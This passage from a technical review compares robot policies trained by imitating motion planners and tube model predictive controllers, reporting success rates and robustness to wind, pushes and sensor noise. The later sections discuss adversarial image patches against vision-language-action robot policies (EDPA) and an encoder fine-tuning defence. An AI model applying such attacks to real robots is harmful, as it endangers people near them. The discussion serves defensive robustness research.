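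Oezen blames limited computing power (a single graphics card with four gigabytes of memory) and the variety of MoveIt's motions, which approached an object sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. The network's squared-error loss handles such variety badly. If half the recordings move left (−1) and half move right (+1), the loss is lowest for a policy that outputs 0, a motion found in none of the recordings. This might explain the touches without grasps, though Oezen did not test it. Among other improvements, Oezen suggests making the planner's grasps more alike, which would reduce generalisation. This suggestion conflicts with the original argument, in which variety was a reason to use planners.

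### How a plan becomes a demonstration

Later projects use far more computing power and follow much the same steps as one another, starting with a random scene. In *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) take a robot, a room and some objects from a library, place the objects at random within set limits, choose one of 174 lighting environments, and shift each camera by up to 5 centimetres and 5 degrees.

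For a simple task such as picking up a cup, a short script next computes a few target poses for the gripper, for example one just short of the cup, one around it and one above the table. Tian and colleagues then use cuRobo, a planner that runs on graphics processors, to compute collision-free joint movements between those poses.

Tasks in which the robot pushes or turns an object with its whole arms need a planner that models contact. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, compute each action $a$ by solving

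$$\min_{a}\; \tfrac12\,\big\|q^{\text{obj}}_{+} - q^{\text{obj}}_{\text{des}}\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_{+} = f(q, a),$$

along with limits on the joints and the object's position. Here $q$ is the current configuration of robot and object, $q_+$ is the configuration one step later, and $q^{\text{obj}}_{\text{des}}$ is the desired pose of the object. The dynamics $f$ change abruptly whenever the robot makes or breaks contact, which makes the problem hard to optimise. Zhu and colleagues therefore smooth the contact forces and assume that everything moves slowly enough to ignore velocity and acceleration.

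Because of these simplifications, the plan may not work under realistic physics. The third step is to execute it in a physics simulator without the smoothing and record the result. Over a whole plan, the object could drift far from its planned path, so Zhu and colleagues divide the plan into chunks and reset the simulation to the planned state at the start of each one. Each chunk serves as a separate demonstration. The resets keep the recordings close to the plan, which also limits how many off-course states they contain.

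The fourth step deals with the many executed plans that fail. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Planning-Guided Diffusion Policy Learning for Generalizable Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation*, discard every run in which the object misses its goal or takes too long to get there. Zhu and colleagues instead relabel the runs, using the pose the object reached as the goal. If a plan was meant to turn an object by 180 degrees but turned it by 150, the recording still correctly demonstrates how to turn it by 150.

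The last step is behaviour cloning, which works exactly as it does with human demonstrations. The policy usually receives simulated camera images or three-dimensional point clouds instead of the exact state the planner used. Zhu and colleagues' policies, however, take the object's pose as input, which a motion-capture system measures on the physical robot. The image attacks described earlier therefore could not affect these policies directly, but an attacker might still interfere with the motion-capture system.

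### Consistent plans are easier to copy

Zhu and colleagues compared training data from two planners for a task in which two industrial arms rotate a 60-centimetre-wide cylinder by 180 degrees on a table. The arms reach their joint limits before the turn is complete, so they must let go and take hold again several times.

One planner was a version of the rapidly-exploring random tree that randomly draws intermediate poses for the cylinder or new grasps. The other was a greedy planner, which always moves the cylinder towards the goal and draws a new grasp only when a joint reaches its limit. Zhu and colleagues trained the same diffusion policy with the same settings on datasets of four sizes from each planner, then tested it in simulation from 100 random starting positions.

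| Training data | 100 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | 5,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 44% | 63% | 88% | 84% |
| Greedy planner | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

A hundred greedy demonstrations gave better results than 5,000 from the random tree. The tree's data stopped helping at around 1,000 demonstrations, since the difference between 88% and 84% is within chance variation for 100 trials. These are clean success rates, and the starting positions came from a slightly smaller area than the training area, so the trials did not test performance near the edges of the data.

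Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by action entropy, which is how widely the demonstrated actions vary in similar states. They could not compute it directly, so they measured its effects on the cylinder. They divided the table into squares of five centimetres and recorded which of 16 directions the cylinder moved in from each square over the next 60 steps. If $p_b$ is the share of movements in direction $b$, the entropy for that square is

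$$H = -\sum_{b=1}^{16} p_b \log_{16} p_b .$$

The entropy is 0 if the cylinder always leaves the square in the same direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally common. An even split between two directions gives 0.25. The random tree had higher entropy than the greedy planner in most squares. Its grasp changes were also hard to predict, because for most of the task the arms were about as likely to change their grip in a given interval as to keep it.

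High entropy matters most when data are scarce. Suppose 100 recorded movements start from the same square. If they all go the same way, the policy has 100 examples of one action. If they divide evenly among 16 directions, it has about six examples of each and must learn the whole distribution from them. Unlike Oezen's network, a diffusion policy can represent several alternatives, but it still needs enough examples of each. Zhu says in NYU Tandon's *New Research Suggests Consistency, Not Complexity, Is the Key to Teaching Robots* that "when every solution looks different, the learning system struggles" to tell what it should imitate.

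However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy. The tree's paths also meandered, and some temporarily moved the cylinder away from the goal, so a policy that copied them perfectly would have meandered too. The greedy data were clearly better for this task, but it is less clear how much of the advantage came from consistency and how much from more direct paths.

The random tree covered slightly more of the possible states, but its policies still did worse. This is consistent with the finding that policies need data from off the usual path, because coverage and action entropy are different properties. In the one-dimensional example, an expert who always responds to an offset $x$ with the action $-0.4x$ has no action entropy, but demonstrations that begin at many different offsets would still cover a wide range of states. The random tree gets its coverage by wandering, which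 also raises action entropy.

In *Stability-Guided Exploration for Diverse Motion Generation*, Cobo-Briesewitz, Burghoff and colleagues (2026) argue that human demonstrations are too narrow and that planners which only refine a single trajectory miss most of the possible solutions. Their tree search runs directly in a simulator and aims for randomly chosen states in which every object is at rest. It found ways to push, pivot, throw and catch a block, and to pull it closer with a hook, without task-specific instructions. They count high entropy as a success, but they measure the entropy of the states visited, not of the actions taken in similar states. Their metrics describe the number and variety of paths and do not measure whether a policy could learn from those paths.

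### States from which the planner has no plan

For their second task, Zhu and colleagues had a 16-joint robotic hand turn a six-centimetre cube in its palm to a chosen orientation. They built a fixed network of routes for this task, because the greedy method would have struggled to find a path and a random tree would have been slow and inconsistent. The network's nodes are the 24 orientations in which the cube's faces line up with the axes, and three precomputed motions connect them. Every orientation lies within 63 degrees of a node. The planner takes the cube to the nearest node, follows the shortest route through the network and finishes with a small adjustment, so the same few motions recur in all the demonstrations.

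Zhu and colleagues used 5,000 short demonstrations of the final adjustment, which varies most, and 1,000 demonstrations of the whole task. They trained a separate policy on each set. In simulation, the two policies together succeeded in 82% of trials on an easier version of the task, where the cube ends flat on the palm, and in 68% of trials with arbitrary target orientations.

Both sets of policies then ran on physical robots without further training. The two arms turned the cylinder correctly in 18 of 20 trials, even though the real cylinder was 25% heavier and a centimetre narrower than the simulated one. Both failures began at the edge of the training area and only slightly exceeded the permitted error. The hand succeeded in 15 of 24 trials on each version of its task. These results measure transfer to hardware and, incidentally, show some tolerance of variation in the object.

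The hand failed most often when the cube landed in a position missing from the training data and the policy could not recover. This happened in simulation too, but more often on the physical hand. The standard remedy is to collect the states in which the policy fails and ask the expert for the correct action in each. Zhu and colleagues could not easily do this because, although a simulator can start a scene in any state, their planner could not find solutions from arbitrary positions.

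Li and colleagues met a related problem with their GLIDE system, in which two arms without grippers turn boxes on a table. In 52% of the failures on the largest rotations, the arms were stuck in a joint configuration that prevented further turning. Li and colleagues suggest generating demonstrations from more varied starting states, including states close to failure.

### Varied objects and noisy sensors

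GLIDE better tests the claim that planners can vary the scene at will, because its policy works from a depth camera and is not given the objects' shapes in advance. Li and colleagues generated 2,000 boxes with random dimensions, weights and friction. They used a greedy planner, both for speed and to make the demonstrations consistent, and kept 12,000 successful trajectories. Generating them took about two days on a 96-processor machine.

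The policy did much better than the planner it had learned from. When every box had to turn by 45 degrees, the planner succeeded in 34% of simulated trials and the policy in 74%. When the rotation was random, up to 150 degrees, the planner succeeded in 16% and the policy in 40%. Filtering probably explains part of this, since the policy learned only from the planner's successful attempts. The policy also responded to new camera data as the box moved. On physical boxes, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the fixed rotation and 38.7% with random ones, almost the same as in simulation.

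More demonstrations helped throughout. With the fixed rotation, the policy succeeded in 33% of simulated trials with 500 demonstrations, 69% with 2,500, 74% with 7,500 and 80% with 12,000. The main evaluation of the 12,000-demonstration condition gave 74%, so differences of this size mean little. With random rotations the policy needed more data, and its success rate rose from 3% to 17%, 33% and 40% over the same four dataset sizes. Zhu and colleagues' greedy data had reached 99% with 100 demonstrations, but for a single cylinder with a fixed goal. When the objects and goals vary, the policy evidently needs thousands of examples even with a consistent planner.

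Li and colleagues also tested the policy on containers unlike anything in its training data. The containers had curved or sloping sides, and some were made of rubber or fabric. The policy succeeded in 66% of 32 trials with the fixed rotation and 28% of 32 trials with random rotations. These trials measure robustness to natural variation, and the losses were moderate for a policy trained only on rigid boxes.

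A second comparison tested sensor noise. Real depth cameras produce stray points that simulated ones do not, so Li and colleagues shifted a small random fraction of the points, such as 0.5%, by large amounts during training. In simulation, the policy trained with this noise succeeded in 74% of trials and the policy trained without it in 75%. On the physical robot, the rates were 80% and 32%. Both policies had learned from the same 12,000 planned trajectories, so in this case robustness to a small change in sensor data came from altering the observations and not from the trajectories alone.

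In *Physics-Driven Data Generation for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2025) varied the physics more systematically, though with human help. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset turned a small simulated cube with their fingers, recording 24 demonstrations in about seven minutes. Software then mapped the finger movements onto a robot hand or a pair of robot arms. Simply replaying the mapped movements rarely worked. On one pair of arms, it succeeded for 5 of the 24 demonstrations, and for at most 3 if the object's size or starting pose changed slightly.

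A trajectory optimiser repaired the motions. For each new trajectory, it drew a random size, weight, friction and starting pose for the object and searched for robot actions that would keep the object close to its demonstrated path. It succeeded in 2,252 of 3,000 attempts on the same arms. The data are only partly planner-generated, because the person's demonstrations supply the overall strategy, including when and where to make contact. Such a strategy is difficult to find with a planner on long tasks.

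Yang and colleagues trained diffusion policies on the original 24 demonstrations and on 500 or 1,000 generated trajectories. The table gives the best result with generated data. The simulated figures come from 48 trials each and the physical ones from 23.

| Robot | 24 human demonstrations | Generated trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, simulated | 21% | 81% |
| KUKA arms, simulated | 56% | 92% |
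| Franka arms, simulated | 29% | 87.5% |
| KUKA arms, physical | 26% | 74% |

Policies trained with the generated data regained contact more often after missing the object, which suggests that the wider range of states helped them learn to recover. They still struggled in states far from any demonstration. The comparison does not show that planned trajectories are better than human ones, because the human dataset was at least twenty times smaller. Adding more trajectories did not always help either. On the physical arms, training with 500 trajectories gave 17 successes and training with 1,000 gave 16. These policies, like Zhu and colleagues', took the object's pose from motion capture, so the experiment did not test how they handle variation in camera images.

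### Datasets with hundreds of thousands of trajectories

Since 2025, researchers have used planners to generate datasets larger than most human-collected robot datasets. Tian and colleagues released one of the most varied datasets, which includes cloth and liquids as well as rigid objects. *MolmoB0T* (Deshpande et al., 2026) uses far more rooms but fewer kinds of task, mainly picking objects up and putting them down. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) covers long household tasks for robots that drive around a kitchen. The table compares these datasets with DROID, which human operators recorded on physical robots.

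| Dataset | Trajectories | Hours | Tasks | Scenes | Computing cost per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 76,000 | 350 | 86 | 564 | none (human operators) |
| Tian and colleagues | 630,000 | 7,433 | 70 | 227 | under $0.003 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 1.7 million | 5,704 | 8 | 94,200 | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Baik and Lee | 200,000 | 2,778 | 35 | 100 | not reported |

At these rates, computing cost less than $1,900 for Tian and colleagues' whole dataset and about $17,000 to $34,000 for Deshpande and colleagues' dataset. Neither sum includes the cost of building the scenes and writing the scripts.

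Some datasets for narrower purposes are even larger. Tian and colleagues list 10 million trajectories for GraspVLA, a model that only grasps objects, and *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) puts the same dataset at a billion images. *Deep Reactive Policy* (2025) describes a network that learned to steer an arm around obstacles from 10 million cuRobo trajectories, and *Flow Motion Policy* (2026) uses about 3.5 million for a similar purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have also started adding planner data to their training mixtures. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for instance, reports 359,848 simulated trajectories from motion-planning programs.

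A dataset can be less varied than its number of trajectories suggests. About 88% of Deshpande and colleagues' trajectories come from one fixed arm, and a script generates these by interpolating between a few gripper poses. By the argument about independent examples, a million runs of the same script probably add much less than a million different behaviours would, even though the images differ in every run.

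### What the large datasets improved

The tests of these three datasets measured clean success, transfer to physical robots and, in some cases, tolerance of changed surroundings, but none included an adversary.

Tian and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They pretrained the VLA model $\pi_0$ from the same starting point on different datasets, fine-tuned every version in the same way, and tested each one on 49 simulated two-armed tasks. They also fine-tuned the official $\pi_0$, which its developers pretrained on a large private collection of real robot data. Fine-tuning used only clean scenes, while the tests had an easy setting with clean scenes and a hard setting with cluttered, randomised ones.

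| Pretraining data | Source | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot data | – | 23.5% | 2.5% |
| Open X-Embodiment | Real robots | 32.5% | 11.0% |
| AgiBot World | Real robots | 52.5% | 12.0% |
| RoboCasa | Simulated, from human demonstrations | 50.0% | 11.0% |
| Official $\pi_0$ data | Real robots | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| InternData-A1 | Planner | 60.0% | 26.5% |

Planner data gave the best results in both settings. The hard setting is more relevant to robustness because it measures natural variation that the fine-tuning did not cover. There, the model pretrained on InternData-A1 kept 44% of its easy-setting success, compared with 36% for the official model and 11% for the model without robot data. It still lost more than half of its successes to clutter and changed scenery, even though these changes were not designed to make it fail.

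The quality of the simulation also mattered. Pretraining on RoboCasa worked nearly as well as pretraining on AgiBot World in simulation, but on two physical tasks the RoboCasa model succeeded in only 23% and 13% of trials. The model pretrained on InternData-A1 succeeded in 90% and 60%. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to InternData-A1's more realistic images and larger amount of data.

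They also removed one type of task at a time from the pretraining data. Dropping simple pick-and-place tasks, which made up 31% of the data, lowered success in the hard setting from 25% to 22.5%. Dropping tasks with doors, lids and drawers, which made up only 12%, lowered it to 19.5%. Tian and colleagues suspect that the variety of the trajectories matters more than their number. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' preference for consistency, since a dataset can contain many different tasks and still show one way of acting in each situation.

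Deshpande and colleagues went further and used no real robot data at any stage. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, describes the usual practice as pretraining on synthetic data and then using real data for the final calibration. In 120 physical pick-and-place trials in four rooms, Deshpande and colleagues' main model succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on real robot data. Opening doors was much harder. A second robot succeeded in only 2 of 9 trials, partly because of hardware faults.

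Much of the gap between the paper's model and $\pi_{0.5}$ comes from the model itself, although the paper attributes the gap to the data. A network with the $\pi_0$ architecture, trained on the same planner data, succeeded in 46.5% of trials, only seven points above $\pi_{0.5}$. The remaining 33 points came from the paper's own architecture and training method. The planner data were still good enough to match or exceed real data, which is a substantial result for clean success on hardware.

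Deshpande and colleagues' tests give less support to the idea that planners help by varying the scene. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved picking both in simulation and on the physical robot. With the number of demonstrations held at 50,000, adding training environments made little difference. Adding more kinds of object helped in simulation, but the benefit on the physical robot soon levelled off. They suggest that the pretrained visual encoder may already generalize to unfamiliar scenery.

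They also froze that encoder during training, to preserve what it had learned from ordinary images. This matters for attacks such as EDPA, which needs only the encoder. A frozen encoder will respond to a patch exactly as it did before, however many trajectories the planner adds, so any improvement would have to come from the layers after it.

Baik and Lee's results make a stronger case for broad training data. They scored robots by task progress, the share of a task's steps completed, in a mock kitchen, a pantry and a real home. A $\pi_{0.5}$ model fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task reached 67.8% in the kitchen where operators had recorded the demonstrations, but only 21.3% in the pantry and 29% in the home. The model trained entirely in simulation averaged 54.4% and performed about equally well in all three places.

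Baik and Lee found that planned trajectories do not fully capture the states a learned policy encounters in use, where small prediction errors lead to changed viewpoints, badly placed wheels and missed grasps. They therefore ran the trained policy in other simulated homes, collected 22,000 of its own trajectories, and trained it again on a mixture of these and the planner's.

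## Generated data that includes disturbances and recoveries

Baik and Lee found gaps in their planned trajectories, which suggests that the case for planner data is stronger when the demonstrations show the robot leaving its course and returning, with a planner or model-based controller supplying the corrections. Zhang and colleagues' result on noisy demonstrations is a reason to expect such data to limit compounding error, but it does not directly apply to an attacker who alters the camera image.

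### A tube around the plan

The most systematic way to generate recoveries uses robust tube model predictive control, a version of model predictive control with a guarantee about disturbances. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, trained flying robots with it. The method starts from a linear model of the robot,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

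where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action and $w_t$ an unknown disturbance. The engineer has to specify a bounded set $\mathcal{W}$ that contains every disturbance the robot should withstand, such as any wind force up to a third of its weight.

At each step, the controller plans nominal states $\bar{x}_t$ and actions $\bar{u}_t$ as if there were no disturbance. The real robot will drift away from this plan, so a feedback law adjusts the action:

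$$u_t = \bar{u}_t + K(x_t - \bar{x}_t).$$

The matrix $K$, computed in advance, sets how strongly the robot responds to a deviation. With this law, the deviation $e_t = x_t - \bar{x}_t$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = (A + BK)\,e_t + w_t,$$

and the engineer chooses $K$ so that deviations shrink when nothing disturbs the robot. There is then a set $\mathcal{Z}$ with a useful property: a deviation that starts inside $\mathcal{Z}$ is still inside it one step later, whichever disturbance in $\mathcal{W}$ occurs. Placing $\mathcal{Z}$ around every state of the nominal plan gives the tube. The plan itself has to keep far enough from walls for the whole tube to be clear of them, and it has to hold some thrust in reserve for the corrections.

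In the earlier one-dimensional example, the expert's correction multiplies any offset by 0.8 per step. If each disturbance is at most 0.01, the tube extends 0.05 to either side of the plan, because $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05$. With a wall at 1, the plan has to stay below 0.95.

A demonstration recorded in calm conditions stays near the middle of the tube, so at each step Tagliabue and How add states $x^+$ from elsewhere in the tube and label each one with the action $\bar{u}_t + K(x^+ - \bar{x}_t)$. These labels supply the corrections that a perfect expert's recordings lack. The robot never has to visit the added states, and computing each label takes one matrix multiplication. Zhu and colleagues' planner, by contrast, could not find solutions from arbitrary positions. Because Tagliabue and How label every added state by the same rule, the extra coverage does not raise action entropy.

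Tagliabue and How approximate the tube's cross-section by a box. Their robot has eight state variables (position, velocity, roll and pitch), so the box has 16 faces and 256 corners. The "sparse" version of the method adds the centre of each face, and the "dense" version adds the corners.

### Flying from one demonstration

The first task was to fly a seven-second figure of eight with a multirotor, a small aircraft with several propellers. All training took place in calm air, except where the method required disturbances. The test added random forces of 25% to 30% of the robot's weight, and the tube allowed for 35%. A trial succeeded if the robot never violated a limit on its state, such as a position limit.

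Tagliabue and How compared ordinary behaviour cloning with DAgger, which lets the partly trained policy control the robot and records what the expert would have done in the states the robot reaches. They combined each with several kinds of extra data. Domain randomisation applies random disturbances while the expert is demonstrating. "Small neighbourhood" uses the same feedback law and the same number of added states as the sparse tube method, but draws them from a region 5% as large as the tube's cross-section. The last column gives the number of demonstrations after which average success first reached 100%.

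| Extra data | Behaviour cloning, success in wind | DAgger, success in wind | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.6% | never reached |
| Small neighbourhood | 53.5% | 83.3% | never reached |
| Domain randomisation | 98.7% | 99.1% | 15 (cloning), 20 (DAgger) |
| Tube, sparse | 99.9% | 100% | 1 |

The small-neighbourhood result is the most informative because that method differs from the tube method only in how far the added states lie from the planned path. The policy needed correctly labelled examples from as far out as the wind could push the robot, not just from close to the path.

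Compared with domain randomisation, the tube mainly saved effort. Both methods ended near 100%, and in simulation total training time was only 7 seconds shorter with the tube (3.8 seconds against 10.8). The saving would matter more on a physical robot, where collecting fifteen demonstrations in artificial wind is inconvenient.

The second task was a full flip, which needs a nonlinear model, so a single matrix $K$ is no longer enough. Instead, at each step Tagliabue and How computed the derivative that describes how the controller's best action would change with a small change in state. After one demonstration, with 25 states added per step, the policy succeeded in every simulated trial in wind. DAgger with domain randomisation had a success rate of 82% after 50 demonstrations, 97% after 100 and 99% after 200. Sampling from the small neighbourhood gave success rates between 81% and 90%, even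 with 50 demonstrations.

The policies also worked on hardware. One trained on a single simulated demonstration flew a figure of eight at up to 3.4 metres per second in wind from three leaf blowers, which was absent from its training. Another, trained on one flight of the physical robot in calm conditions, handled a hanging load and a board that added drag. Tagliabue and How also compared the tube policy in flight with one trained by DAgger with domain randomisation on 10 or 20 demonstrations, and the two stayed about equally close to the expert's path. For the flip, they used two demonstrations and about 100 seconds of training. The robot completed all five flips without added disturbances and all six with a hanging load or a drag board, although they made the low-level attitude controller stiffer for those six.

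These are strong results for robustness to physical disturbances, but the guarantee covers the controller, not the network that imitates it. Tagliabue and How list certificates for the network as future work. They also estimated the tube by simulating random disturbances and drawing a box around the resulting deviations. Because random disturbances partly cancel out, the box may not contain the worst-case deviation. The simulated wind in the tests was also random, and they did not search for the sequence of gusts most likely to crash the robot.

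The guarantee also doesn't cover disturbances outside $\mathcal{W}$. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (Zhao, Tagliabue and How, 2023) added a second network that infers the current conditions from the robot's recent states and actions. In simulation, the adaptive policy kept its average position error to 6.1 centimetres in wind 36% stronger than any in its training, but this is an experimental result that the tube does not guarantee.

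### Adding the matching camera images

The policies above receive the robot's state directly. A policy that uses a camera needs an image for every added state, but no camera recorded one. Tagliabue and How (2022) solved this in *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning* by building a three-dimensional model of the flight space from 145 photographs. For each state drawn from the tube, software renders the view from a virtual camera at the corresponding position and angle, then pairs the image with the action from the feedback law.

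This version also widens the tube to allow for perception errors. The expert controller estimates its position from the camera with an error $v_t$, which can take any value in a second bounded set $\mathcal{V}$. The tube must contain every deviation that disturbances from $\mathcal{W}$ and perception errors from $\mathcal{V}$ can cause together.

In simulation with sensor noise and wind, the camera policy needed one demonstration to exceed 90% success, while DAgger with domain randomisation needed 120. Plain behaviour cloning still failed in more than 99% of trials after 150 demonstrations.

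In *Tube-NeRF*, Tagliabue and How (2023) applied the method to a real aircraft. They replaced the three-dimensional model with a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs to render realistic new views of a scene. About 100 images from a single real flight were enough to train it. They also reused photographs from that flight whenever the robot's estimated state lay inside the tube, and relabelled them with the appropriate correction. To prepare the policy for visual changes in the room, they randomly changed the images' brightness and added random blur, noise and blanked-out rectangles.

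In simulated wind and sensor noise, this policy succeeded in every trial after two demonstrations, while the best alternative, DAgger with domain randomisation, succeeded in 62% of trials after 150 demonstrations. Tagliabue and How then made more than 30 real flights with policies trained on a single demonstration. The policy had to infer its horizontal position from images alone, but it received its altitude, velocity and tilt from an estimator that used a motion-capture system.

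### Moving the object during a planned grasp

Tube methods rely on a model in which small deviations have roughly proportional effects, which suits flight better than grasping. For manipulation, *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the object and uses a motion planner to compute the recovery. Just before the simulated gripper touches the object, the software moves the object 2 to 20 centimetres along each axis of the table and turns it to a random angle. The planner then computes a new approach from the gripper's current position, and the recording includes the whole detour. This can happen up to three times in one trajectory.

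The displacements in these trajectories are random and not optimised to make the policy fail, so they represent natural variation, although Dong and colleagues call the trajectories adversarial. In the test, a physical humanoid robot had to pick a plug out of a deep bin and put it in a neighbouring one, with 20 trials per policy. The table shows policies trained only in simulation. ACT is a fairly small transformer policy without large-scale pretraining, and $\pi_0$ is the VLA model described earlier.

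| Policy | Simulated training data | Reached the object | Succeeded at first attempt | Succeeded within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Ordinary plans | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| ACT | With displacements | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| ACT | With displacements and realistic rendering | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| $\pi_0$ | Ordinary plans | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| $\pi_0$ | With displacements | 75% | 60% | 70% |
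| $\pi_0$ | With displacements and realistic rendering | 80% | 60% | 75% |

Displacements helped both policies find the object. They helped less with the rest of the task, especially for ACT, which often reached the plug but then failed to extract it.

In a further test, a person suddenly moved the plug while the robot was working. All the policies were versions of $\pi_0$ also trained on 35 human demonstrations. The version trained with ordinary plans reached the plug in 6 of 20 trials and succeeded at the first attempt in 5. The version trained with displacements reached it in 16 and succeeded in 12. The difference in reaching the plug is not plausibly due to chance, but the difference in successes is borderline for samples of this size. Realistic rendering made no further difference.

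The policy trained with displacements succeeded on its first attempt 65% of the time without interference, and this rate fell very little when the plug moved. Dong and colleagues give no undisturbed result for the comparison policy trained on the same human demonstrations, so part of its deficit may have existed even without the disturbance.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of recoveries. In the ordinary plans, the objects lay mostly near the centre of the workspace, and their orientations mostly fell within half of the full range. The displacements spread the objects across the whole workspace and all orientations. The comparison did not include a dataset of uninterrupted grasps with equally varied starting positions, which would have shown how much of the gain came from coverage alone.

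### A person who interferes with the demonstration

Disturbances can also improve data collected without a planner. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person operated a robot remotely while a second person interfered. When the gripper came within 15 centimetres of a piece of fruit, the second person pushed or turned the fruit. They also moved the plate it was supposed to go on, and sometimes changed the instruction halfway through. The operator had to adapt, and sometimes missed and tried again, so the recordings contain real recoveries.

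Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of $\pi_0$ on 80 episodes with interference (96,000 frames) and, for comparison, another on 120 ordinary episodes (90,000 frames). When an evaluator moved the fruit or the plate during the test, the model trained with interference succeeded in 88% of attempts on average, and the other model succeeded in none.

This result is weaker evidence for disturbed demonstrations than it appears, because the test placed the fruit all over the table. The model trained on ordinary episodes failed every attempt with the fruit spread out this way, even when nobody moved anything. It had picked up the fruit every time when the fruit was near the centre and the table was at its standard height. Its failure therefore comes from the narrow range of positions in its training data, and moving the fruit could not lower its score further. The disturbed episodes also included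 different table heights, which the ordinary ones did not.

The comparison of dataset sizes has the same problem. A model trained on about a fifth of the disturbed data averaged 65% over static and disturbed tests, while a model trained on the full ordinary dataset averaged 24%. Most of that difference comes from the disturbed tests, where the model trained on ordinary data scored zero. Both models succeeded half the time in undisturbed picking.

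Collecting a frame took about the same time with either method, but interference requires two people and makes the demonstrations less consistent. When Huang and colleagues trained the smaller ACT policy on disturbed data, its grasps oscillated if the object's height changed. They attribute this partly to the small model's difficulty fitting inconsistent actions.

In a test that comes closer to an attack on the image, Huang and colleagues replaced the picture from one wrist camera with zeros. The model trained with interference still succeeded in 55% of attempts on average, while the other model never succeeded. Attention maps showed that the first model relied more on the cameras that still worked. This robustness to a broken sensor is useful, but an adversarial patch supplies false information rather than just removing information, and it is not obvious why a policy would disregard a camera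 that appears to be working.

### Physical disturbances and image attacks

The tube controller has one kind of adversarial robustness, because its guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances in $\mathcal{W}$, including one in which an attacker picks the worst possible gust at each step. The guarantee would also cover pushes like those in Shi and colleagues' experiments if the engineer had set the disturbance bound high enough and the model described the robot well. A policy that copied the controller accurately throughout the tube would have the same protection.

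The guarantee assumes that the robot applies the feedback law in every state it reaches, and an image attack breaks this assumption. The set $\mathcal{W}$ limits how far a disturbance can move the robot between decisions, but it doesn't limit the decision itself. An attacker who alters the image can change the action even when the robot is exactly on its planned path, where the training data are densest.

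The one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. If an attack can shift each action by up to $d$, this error adds to the disturbance of 0.01, and the robot can end up as far as

$$\frac{0.01 + d}{1 - 0.8}$$

from its plan. The linear policy at the start had its action shifted by 0.64, which on the same scale would allow an offset of 3.25, or 65 times the width for which the engineer designed the tube.

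Rendering more camera images does not close this gap. Apart from small changes to the camera's mounting and the random image effects, the views in Tube-NeRF depend on five numbers (the robot's three position coordinates, roll and pitch). Each image has 12,288 pixels. Sampling the tube densely teaches the policy how the image changes along those five directions, but an attacker can change the image in any of thousands of other directions, including patterns that no camera position would produce. In Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, too, the amount of data needed grows with the number of pixels, not with the number of ways the robot can move. The random image effects cover some of these other directions, but similar augmentation gave no protection in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

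Recovery data might even make a policy easier to attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that policies trained on static scenes rely too much on the object's starting position and too little on the live image. If training with displacements corrects this, the policy becomes better at following a plug that has moved, but it might also more readily follow one that an attacker has only made appear to move. This is a conjecture that none of the HyperSim experiments tested.

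The tube can still help if an image attack is short or weak. In the example, an attack that shifts every action by 0.02 needs four steps to push the robot out of the tube. If it stops before then, the robot is still in a state that its training covered, and the policy can bring it back. A shift of 0.64 pushes the robot out in one step. Wu and colleagues' patch needed five action chunks to put most of their simulated robots beyond recovery. To help against such an attack, a tube would have to be wide enough to include those states, and a controller would have to be able to return from them.

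Another method that limited the attack's effect on perception would also help. Tube-NeRF's expert allows for errors of up to 0.6 metres in each horizontal coordinate of its position estimate, and its guarantee holds whether or not those errors are accidental. If no permitted change to the image could mislead the policy by more than that, the tube would limit how far the robot strays. But training on states from the tube does not keep perception errors within that limit. Tagliabue and How based the 0.6 metres on how badly vision-based position estimators can perform in their flight space, where nobody was manipulating the images.

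## The case for defending against attacks directly

Recovery data helps a policy only while its perception errors stay small, and an image attack can make them large. A direct defence tries to limit those errors at their source. The argument for this approach is that policies are fragile because of how their image encoders respond to optimised patterns, and behaviour cloning does not discourage this response. Suppose two encoders produce the same features for every recorded image, but a patch scrambles the features of only one. Both have the same cloning loss, so training does not favour the more robust encoder. More ordinary demonstrations would not correct this, because they contain no optimised patches.

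Some earlier results fit the argument. EDPA defeats OpenVLA by attacking only its encoder, and an ordinary image classifier remained defenceless after its training set grew elevenfold. The argument also allows for the suspicion that small datasets made OpenVLA's encoder fragile, since narrow data may have created a weakness that more data of the same kind would not remove.

### Fine-tuning the encoder on attacked images

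Xu and colleagues proposed a defence alongside EDPA. They keep the original encoder $E_0$ unchanged and train a copy of it, $E$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\alpha\,\|E(v) - E_0(v)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta) - E_0(v)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $v$ is a clean camera image, $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with an adversarial patch added, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged. The second trains the encoder to produce, from a patched image, the features that the original encoder gives for the clean one. The loss contains no actions, so training needs no new demonstrations. The language model behind the encoder can stay the same because it still receives the kind of features it was trained on.

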